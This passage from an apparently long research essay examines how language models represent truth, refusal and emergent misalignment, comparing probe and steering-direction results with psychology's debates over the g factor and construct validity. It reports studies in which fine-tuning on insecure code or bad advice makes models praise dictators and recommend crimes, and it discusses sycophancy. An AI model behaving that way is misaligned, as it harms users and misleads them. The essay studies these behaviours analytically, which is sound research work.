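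The example with three features predicts part of this result. Adding a vector of length one along (1, 1, 1) changes each feature by 0.58, while adding a vector of the same length along the right feature changes that feature by 1. A direction that combines several specific directions should therefore steer less well than the right specific direction.

The example doesn't explain why the general direction made answers worse. Ying and colleagues think it did so because it was trained partly on sycophancy data. The direction specific to sycophancy made answers even worse.

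### What a low cosine similarity can hide

The probe for definitional truth worked almost perfectly on empirical truth, yet the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the empirical-truth probe was close to zero. Researchers who looked only at the cosine similarity would have concluded that the model represents the two kinds of truth separately.

Ying and colleagues predicted transfer much better with a similarity that takes into account how much the activations vary along each direction. If a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the weighted similarity is

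aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)).

Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98). The plain cosine accounted for 56 percent.

Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, but their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83 (own calculation). The probes point in nearly opposite directions but give similar scores because they differ only in their weight on the second number, which hardly varies. In the truth data, fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions held most of the variation, so the probes could have different weights on thousands of the others and still give similar scores.

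A high cosine similarity can mislead in the same way. The weight vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but if the corresponding inputs have variances of 1 and 100, the variance-weighted similarity is −0.83 (own calculation).

The product aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the weighted similarity is the correlation between their scores on the test data (own calculation). This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising, because a dataset's own probe is nearly perfect and any probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well. The measure is also less useful for predicting transfer to a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

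Low cosines between probe weights are therefore poor evidence that a model represents two things separately. This applies to the near-zero cosines between Pan and colleagues' refusal probe and the directions from safety training.

Differences of means are less vulnerable to this problem because they can't have a large component along a direction in which the activations barely vary. For two groups of equal size, the variance along any direction is at least a quarter of the squared gap between the group averages, so the gap can't exceed two standard deviations (own calculation). Many of the low cosines in refusal research, including those between harmfulness and refusal directions, come from differences of means.

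Covariance is also the wrong weight for comparing steering vectors, because later layers can respond strongly to a direction along which activations vary little. The comparison should instead weight each direction by how strongly the output responds to it, for example by replacing Σ with the average of JᵀJ.

### Misaligned models that share a direction

Emergent misalignment became known through Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions. Describing the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by the independent researcher Mohammed Nadaf, puts the original rate of misaligned answers at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48.

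Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared versions of one model that had become misaligned through training on different harmful datasets. According to Nadaf, these versions' difference-of-means directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one version's direction throughout the network cut its share of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from two other versions cut theirs by 90 and 78 percent.

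This transfer is stronger than expected from the cosine similarities alone. If each model's misalignment depends on its own direction, and two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, ablating one leaves 36 percent of the signal along the other (1 − 0.8² = 0.36, own calculation). Either the directions that misalignment depends on are more similar across models than the difference-of-means directions are, or removing part of the signal is enough to stop most misaligned answers.

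Soligo and colleagues warn against a one-dimensional reading of their results, because the model may represent misalignment in several dimensions even if a single direction is effective.

#### Advice and code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement extends to other kinds of training data. The researchers trained models on harmful advice, insecure code and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets so that, for instance, bad medical advice became the output of a computer function.

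| Model | Training data | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

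Rewriting medical advice as code changed the direction more than replacing it with opinions about music did, so the advice-trained models probably share some of what they do because their training data has the same format. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent. Removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code instead raised the medical model's rate to 15.28 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that there may be no misalignment direction common to all training data.

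The increase is odd, because the code direction is nearly perpendicular to the medical direction and ablating it should have done very little. At the cosines in this study, the ablation removes at most 1 percent of the component along the medical direction (own calculation). The code direction may also carry something that suppresses misalignment in the medical model, in which case misalignment in this model depends on at least two directions, one that promotes it and one that suppresses it. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because incoherent replies don't count as misaligned. However, the test covers only one pair of models.

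#### A subspace found before the harmful training

A direction computed from a misaligned model may be a product of the harmful training. Nadaf therefore looked for the relevant structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's activations on the reply therefore came from the description.

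Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of the differences for each subject. Nadaf chose the number four, so the rank-4 subspaces don't measure how many dimensions misalignment has.

The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. However, random subspaces are a weak baseline. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf computed in the same way, overlapped even more across subjects (0.801). The shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style subspace, so the persona subspace doesn't mainly represent style.

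The training experiments are much stronger evidence:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training only | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, persona vector added while answering | up to 45.4% |

The persona subspace was fixed before the harmful training began, so it wasn't chosen for its effect on a misaligned model. Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

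Nadaf tested only one model, and the random subspace matched the real one in rank but not in how much of the activations it removed. The narrow behavior also vanished, with a score for how well the model had learned to give bad advice falling from 0.90 to 0. The intervention may have stopped the bad advice from generalizing only because it kept the model from learning it at all.

Nadaf notes that the score for the narrow behavior comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so its collapse isn't independent evidence. The experiment can't show whether the intervention removed a misalignment mechanism or the model's ability to portray a bad character. It also can't show whether removing one of the directions would have been enough.

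Removing the subspace after the harmful training reduced misalignment by only 36 percent. The trained model may also express misalignment in other ways, or the intervention may be weaker at that stage. Either way, the evidence that the model needs the subspace to become misaligned is stronger than the evidence that the subspace alone keeps it misaligned.

### Shared directions and evidence from other methods

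Truthfulness and emergent misalignment both look more like a mixture of general and specific factors, as in modern models of intelligence, than like a single dimension. Truth directions transfer between facts and fiction but not to lies that please an expert, and misalignment directions transfer between kinds of advice but not to code. The general truth direction classifies well but hardly steers the model, so it could be a combination produced by the probe. But the shared misalignment direction changed the behavior of models that were not used to compute it, which is harder to attribute to the method.

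Most of this evidence still starts with a comparison of two groups. For truthfulness, the main exception is Marks and Tegmark's principal component analysis, which doesn't use the labels "true" and "false". The first two components still separated true statements from false ones well, but Marks and Tegmark had chosen statements that varied in little except truth. In Ying and colleagues' more varied data, true and false statements were mixed together along the main components, so truth does not generally dominate a model's activations.

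Li and colleagues studied emergent misalignment using distance between activations instead of a contrast between good and bad answers. Before the harmful training, they measured how far a model's activation on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activation on the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data later drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used the best layer in each case, which makes the correlation look stronger. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before the narrow training predict how well aligned a model's answers will be afterward.

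Li and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that the models acquire a general evil persona. When they instead instructed four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in Olmo the correlation was almost the same for the instructed model as for the trained one.

The uneven spread of misalignment is also compatible with a single direction. Training could move activations along one line, but move them farther for prompts that resemble the training data. The distance results are therefore stronger evidence against a uniform change in behavior than against a one-dimensional change.

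Nadaf also examined the first step of training, without using a persona direction. In 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, a step on insecure code moved the model toward misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose did. This suggests that the link to broad misalignment exists before training. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on ordinary chat data had a slightly larger effect relative to its size than a step on insecure code did.

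Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how much each head moved activations along that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

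The ranking still depended on differences of means, and all three came from the same pairs of answers, which may have increased the overlap. The next test depended less on the direction. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output and scored the text that the copy wrote:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
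|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but the reductions were larger than those from any of the ten random sets the team tried for each copy. This is good evidence that the three copies rely on some of the same components. It doesn't establish how many dimensions are involved, because one attention head can write to many directions at once.

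## The dispute over treating a factor as a real thing

Results like these make it natural to say a model has a misalignment direction, much as psychologists say people have general intelligence. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a real thing with causes and effects.

### Gould's charge

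Much of Gould's book is about how measurements were used to rank groups of people, but his argument about g doesn't depend on that history. Factor analysis describes test scores by placing axes among them. Spearman put one axis through the middle of the tests and called it general intelligence, or g. Thurstone rotated the axes so that each lay near a cluster of similar tests, which left no general axis. The two sets of axes reproduce the correlations equally well. Gould therefore asked how g could be a real entity if it is only "one of numerous possible ways to position axes".

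Suppose there are two verbal and two mathematical tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.58, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.40. Two factors can reproduce these correlations in at least three ways. The table gives each test's loadings, or weights, on the two factors (own calculation).

| Factors | Verbal tests | Mathematical tests |
|---|---|---|
| General, and verbal against mathematical | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and −0.30 |
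| Verbal and mathematical, uncorrelated | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.71 |
| Verbal and mathematical, correlated at 0.69 | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 |

With a general factor, the correlation between a verbal and a mathematical test is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.40. With two uncorrelated factors, it is 0.71 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.71, which is also 0.40. Gould was right that we can't determine from the correlations which description is true.

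But rotation doesn't remove the overlap between tests, which is what led Spearman to propose g. The overlap appears as the mathematical tests' loading of 0.28 on the verbal factor if the factors are uncorrelated, and as the correlation of 0.69 between the factors if they are correlated. Thurstone eventually preferred correlated factors and accepted a general factor behind them, as the psychologist John B. Carroll (1995) points out in a commentary on *The Mismeasure of Man*.

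### The replies from Carroll and Jensen

Carroll's main reply is that factor analysts don't regard factors as physical things. A factor is a source of variance, an abstraction like gravity or mass, and the claim that it causes anything is a hypothesis that needs further evidence. In *The g Factor* (1998), the psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g, similarly says that g is neither a cognitive process nor a design feature of the brain, and that a factor itself needs explaining.

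Carroll also thinks Gould badly underestimated how much the general factor explains. Gould wrote that a general factor extracted from correlated abilities rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll estimates that it typically accounts for about half of the variance that a test shares with other tests.

Jensen also argues that g would be an artifact if psychologists built tests only from questions that happened to correlate and discarded the rest. But he reports that psychologists have spent a century looking for even a few mental test questions that are truly uncorrelated, without success. This is the best argument against Gould, because the correlations could mathematically have been zero or negative. If an artifact is a result that the method would have returned whatever the data, the positive correlations are not an artifact, even though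 any set of positive correlations will yield a general axis if someone looks for one.

Jensen's evidence that g is stable across methods of factor analysis is weaker than it looks. One analysis applied ten methods to 24 tests taken by 145 students. The resulting lists of g loadings had congruence coefficients of 0.991 to 1.000. This coefficient is a cosine similarity computed without subtracting each list's average, so any two lists of positive numbers tend to score high. Two unrelated lists with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would score about 0.92 (own calculation).

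Another study applied 14 methods to ten tests taken by 9,173 military recruits, and the resulting g scores had an average correlation of 0.984. But if all ten tests correlate at 0.5, two totals calculated with unrelated lists of positive weights like those above correlate at 0.99 (own calculation). Jensen also left out the methods Gould's argument relies on, which prevent a general factor from appearing. The results show that if an analyst allows a general factor, the method of calculating it hardly matters.

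Agreement between different test batteries is better evidence that g is stable, though Carroll concedes that a mostly verbal battery may give a g biased toward verbal ability. Jensen argues that g also predicts success at school and work. That is a good reason to keep calculating g, and it holds whichever axes are chosen. But a sum of many unrelated advantages could predict success just as well, so prediction doesn't show that g is a single cause.

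Gould was right that factor analysis can't establish a single thing in the head, but using the method doesn't require believing in one, as Carroll correctly argued. A weak argument for g also doesn't show that no such cause exists, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Missing the g-spot* (2007). Thomson, who showed that dice could imitate a general factor, perhaps had the most defensible position. According to Tredoux, Thomson accepted factor analysis as a description and doubted only the causal claims based on it.

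### What kind of thing a latent variable is

A common factor is a latent variable, an unobserved variable in a statistical model. Psychologists disagree about whether a latent variable is a real cause of the scores, a convenient summary of them, or a construction that gets its meaning from a theory.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that latent variable models make sense only if the variable is real. One reason to agree is that the models treat estimates of the variable as more or less accurate. If the variable were only a summary of the scores, there would be no separate true value for the estimates to differ from.

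Operationalism, the opposing view, holds that latent traits exist only through the equations that define them. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, objects that this is hard to reconcile with the care psychologists take in developing tests. Jensen moved toward operationalism by dropping the word "intelligence" and making the g factor itself the object of study. Anderson (2000), in *An unassailable defense of g but a siren-song for theories of intelligence*, finds Jensen's case for g compelling but considers this step a serious mistake.

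Some variables are clearly summaries. Borsboom (2006) points out that a person's score on a principal component is calculated from their test scores, much as a total is calculated from its items. The component score therefore can't have caused the test scores.

The difference of means is a summary in this sense, since a researcher computes it from hundreds of prompts and it doesn't occur in any single run of the model. The projection of one activation onto it is a weighted sum, like a principal component score. But neural networks work by computing weighted sums, so a later layer may compute this one and act on it, whereas nothing in a person's head adds up ten test scores after the tests are over. Borsboom's objection to principal components as causes therefore doesn't rule out projections as causes. Whether a projection is a cause depends on what the later layers compute.

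A name can hide whether a factor is a real thing or only a summary. Borsboom's chapter *Latent variables* opens with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's warning that trouble starts when people turn the adjective "able" into the noun "ability". Similarly, turning "the model refuses" into "the model's refusal direction" makes the direction sound like a part of the model, even if it only summarizes many prompts.

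### Differences between cases and steps within a case

Gravity is in one respect a poor comparison for g, the general intelligence factor, because gravity acts on each falling object, whereas a source of variance like g exists only in a group.

Suppose people with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic only because of differences in schooling. A factor analysis of these two skills and several others that schools teach would find a general factor that correctly describes how people differ. But one person may store words and arithmetic entirely separately, so that learning a hundred new words wouldn't improve their arithmetic. The general factor wouldn't correspond to any step in how that person solves a problem.

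Borsboom and colleagues argue that differences in a latent variable may cause differences in test scores between people, even if the variable has no causal role within any one person. To draw conclusions about individuals, a researcher has to model the processes within each individual.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within each person. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. The objection has some force. If g causes the difference between Anna's and Ben's scores, then raising Ben's g to Anna's level should raise his score, which is a claim about a cause within Ben.

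Language models provide a simple example of a factor that describes only differences between cases. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor in models' benchmark scores appears to reflect model size. Larger models do better on most tests, but no model uses its own size as an input when answering a question.

Similarly, a direction can describe how prompts differ even if the model doesn't use it to process any single prompt. In the three-feature model of refusal, projecting onto the difference of means, (1, 1, 1), separates the two groups of prompts perfectly. But the model refuses when the largest of the three features is high enough, and it never computes that projection.

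An experiment on a single prompt can show whether the projection decides refusal. Changing the activation of a malware prompt from (3, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) leaves its projection at 1.73 but lowers its largest feature from 3 to 1. If the model refuses only when the largest feature exceeds 1.5, it stops refusing after this change. It would have kept refusing if the projection decided refusal (own calculation).

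Ordinary steering doesn't test this, because adding (1, 1, 1) raises the projection and all three features together. A researcher has to hold the projection fixed while changing the rest of the activation. The resulting activation should also be one that a real prompt could produce, perhaps a request that mildly involves all three harms. An unnatural activation might affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

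### Construct validity

Psychologists also needed a way to decide whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a general answer, called construct validity. A construct is a theoretical attribute, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. In their account, its meaning comes from a network of predictions that connect it to observations and to other constructs. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before an exam and fall after a calming drug. The more of these predictions hold, the stronger the case that the test measures anxiety.

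The name "refusal direction" implies such a network too. If the direction represents an upcoming refusal, projections onto it should be high for harmless requests that the model refuses and low for harmful ones that it answers. Adding the direction should cause refusals without changing the model's judgment of whether a request is harmful. The direction also shouldn't separate harmful from harmless requests in a base model, which refuses neither.

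The last prediction failed for Arditi and colleagues' vectors, so "harmfulness" fits them better. Adding the vectors made chat models refuse, but both names predict that. The network is useful because it prompts researchers to look for experiments in which the two names predict different results, such as Zhao and colleagues' test, which asked models whether a request could cause harm.

A network also has a weakness. When a prediction fails, a researcher can blame the theory instead of the test and revise the theory until everything fits. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, start from a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if its scores do measure that attribute. In the causal version that Borsboom defends, the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores.

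Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. The paper is mainly about benchmarks, but Freiesleben also doubts that interpretability could show that a capability such as reasoning exists inside a model, because researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark, and the evidence for broader psychological attributes is fragmentary.

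This doubt is reasonable when applied to reasoning but weaker for refusal, a much narrower behavior. Steering and ablation provide some of the evidence that the causal account requires, since changing the projection changes whether the model refuses. But an intervention can't show that the researcher has named the projection correctly. Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat the accounts as complementary. That seems right for directions, since interventions can test the causal claim while the network of predictions tests the name.

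### Two behaviors and two methods

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a practical check, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the results. If the methods measure distinct traits, measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

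Suppose a researcher uses two methods to look for a direction for each of two behaviors: refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One method takes the difference between the mean activations on the two sides of a contrast set. The other averages the gradient of a score for the behavior over different prompts. The researcher then projects the activations from many new prompts onto all four directions and correlates the projections.

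In this invented example, each set of projections has a variance of 1 and is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: 0.8 times a signal for the behavior, 0.4 times something the method picks up regardless of the behavior, and a remainder specific to that direction. The two behaviors' signals are uncorrelated with each other, as are the two methods' contributions. The numbers in brackets are correlations between a measurement and its repeat with fresh prompts of the same type, which changes only the remainder.

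| Passing (invented numbers) | Refusal, means | Sycophancy, means | Refusal, gradient | Sycophancy, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, means | (0.80) | | | |
| Sycophancy, means | 0.16 | (0.80) | | |
| Refusal, gradient | 0.64 | 0 | (0.80) | |
| Sycophancy, gradient | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 | (0.80) |

The two refusal directions share only the behavior's signal, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two difference-of-means directions share only what the method adds, so their correlation is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The matrix passes because 0.64 is higher than 0.16.

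Suppose the weights are reversed, with 0.4 for the behavior and 0.8 for the method. This could happen if, in both contrast sets, one group of prompts came from an internet forum and the other from textbook exercises, and the gradient method had its own bias.

| Failing (invented numbers) | Refusal, means | Sycophancy, means | Refusal, gradient | Sycophancy, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, means | (0.80) | | | |
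| Sycophancy, means | 0.64 | (0.80) | | |
| Refusal, gradient | 0.16 | 0 | (0.80) | |
| Sycophancy, gradient | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | (0.80) |

Repeated measurements correlate at 0.80 in both matrices, so a researcher can't detect the failure by checking whether a direction replicates. A researcher who used only differences of means would see a correlation of 0.64 between refusal and sycophancy. Spearman's correction for attenuation would raise it to 0.64/0.80 = 0.80, and the researcher might report a general factor behind both behaviors, although the correlation comes entirely from the method.

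The matrix works only if the methods have different sources of error. A difference of means and a linear probe from the same contrast set would both reflect any irrelevant difference between the two groups of prompts, and in the matrix this would look like agreement about the behavior. A better test would take the contrast sets from separate sources, or compare a method that uses a contrast set with one that doesn't.

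The directions that Li and colleagues found in misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 32B can fill part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the content of the training data as the trait and its format as the method. They fail the test, because directions from the same content in different formats agreed less (0.46) than directions from different content in the same format (0.80). But the format may affect more than the measurement here, since a model might learn to misbehave in a different way from code than from advice. The failure is therefore evidence against calling any one of these directions "the misalignment direction", but it is not evidence that they represent nothing.

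Nadaf's subspaces for personas and writing styles do better on this test. The persona subspaces from different subjects overlapped more with one another than the shared persona subspace did with the shared style subspace. But this is a lenient version of the test, because Nadaf computed all the subspaces by the same procedure and varied only the subject.

### What full access to a model changes

Psychologists observe people's answers but very little of the process that produces them. Interpretability researchers can read every activation in a model, change any of them exactly, and run the model again with everything else unchanged. Several of the objections to treating g, the general factor of intelligence, as a real thing therefore don't apply to factors found in models.

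Factor indeterminacy doesn't affect projections, because researchers can observe activations completely. They can also investigate Thomson's alternative to g directly by checking which features take part in each refusal. This requires deciding what counts as a feature, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is only one possible answer.

Researchers can test Weinberger's objection in models because they can intervene exactly. Nobody can raise Ben's g without changing anything else about him, but a researcher can raise one projection on one prompt and see what happens. The intervention also settles the direction of causation between the projection and the reply, which correlations between test scores can't do.

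A model with the same weights and prompt also produces the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences, whereas a person who takes a test twice may remember the questions, be tired or have learned something in between. If a researcher changes one activation and generates the reply without random sampling, any substantial change in the reply comes from the intervention. The projection for a single prompt also doesn't have the kind of measurement error that Spearman had to correct for, so the remaining random error comes from the choice of prompts used to compute the direction.

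Gould's argument about axes still applies to a subspace with several dimensions, because researchers can choose and name different axes in it. How later layers use the subspace may favor one set of axes, but it doesn't have to, since a layer may use many combinations of them.

Carroll's concession about verbal tests also applies here, because researchers choose the prompts just as psychologists choose the tests. Complete access to the activations doesn't correct for a narrow choice of prompts. For example, a direction computed only from requests for help with crimes may be a poor guide to how the model handles a request with a missing attachment.
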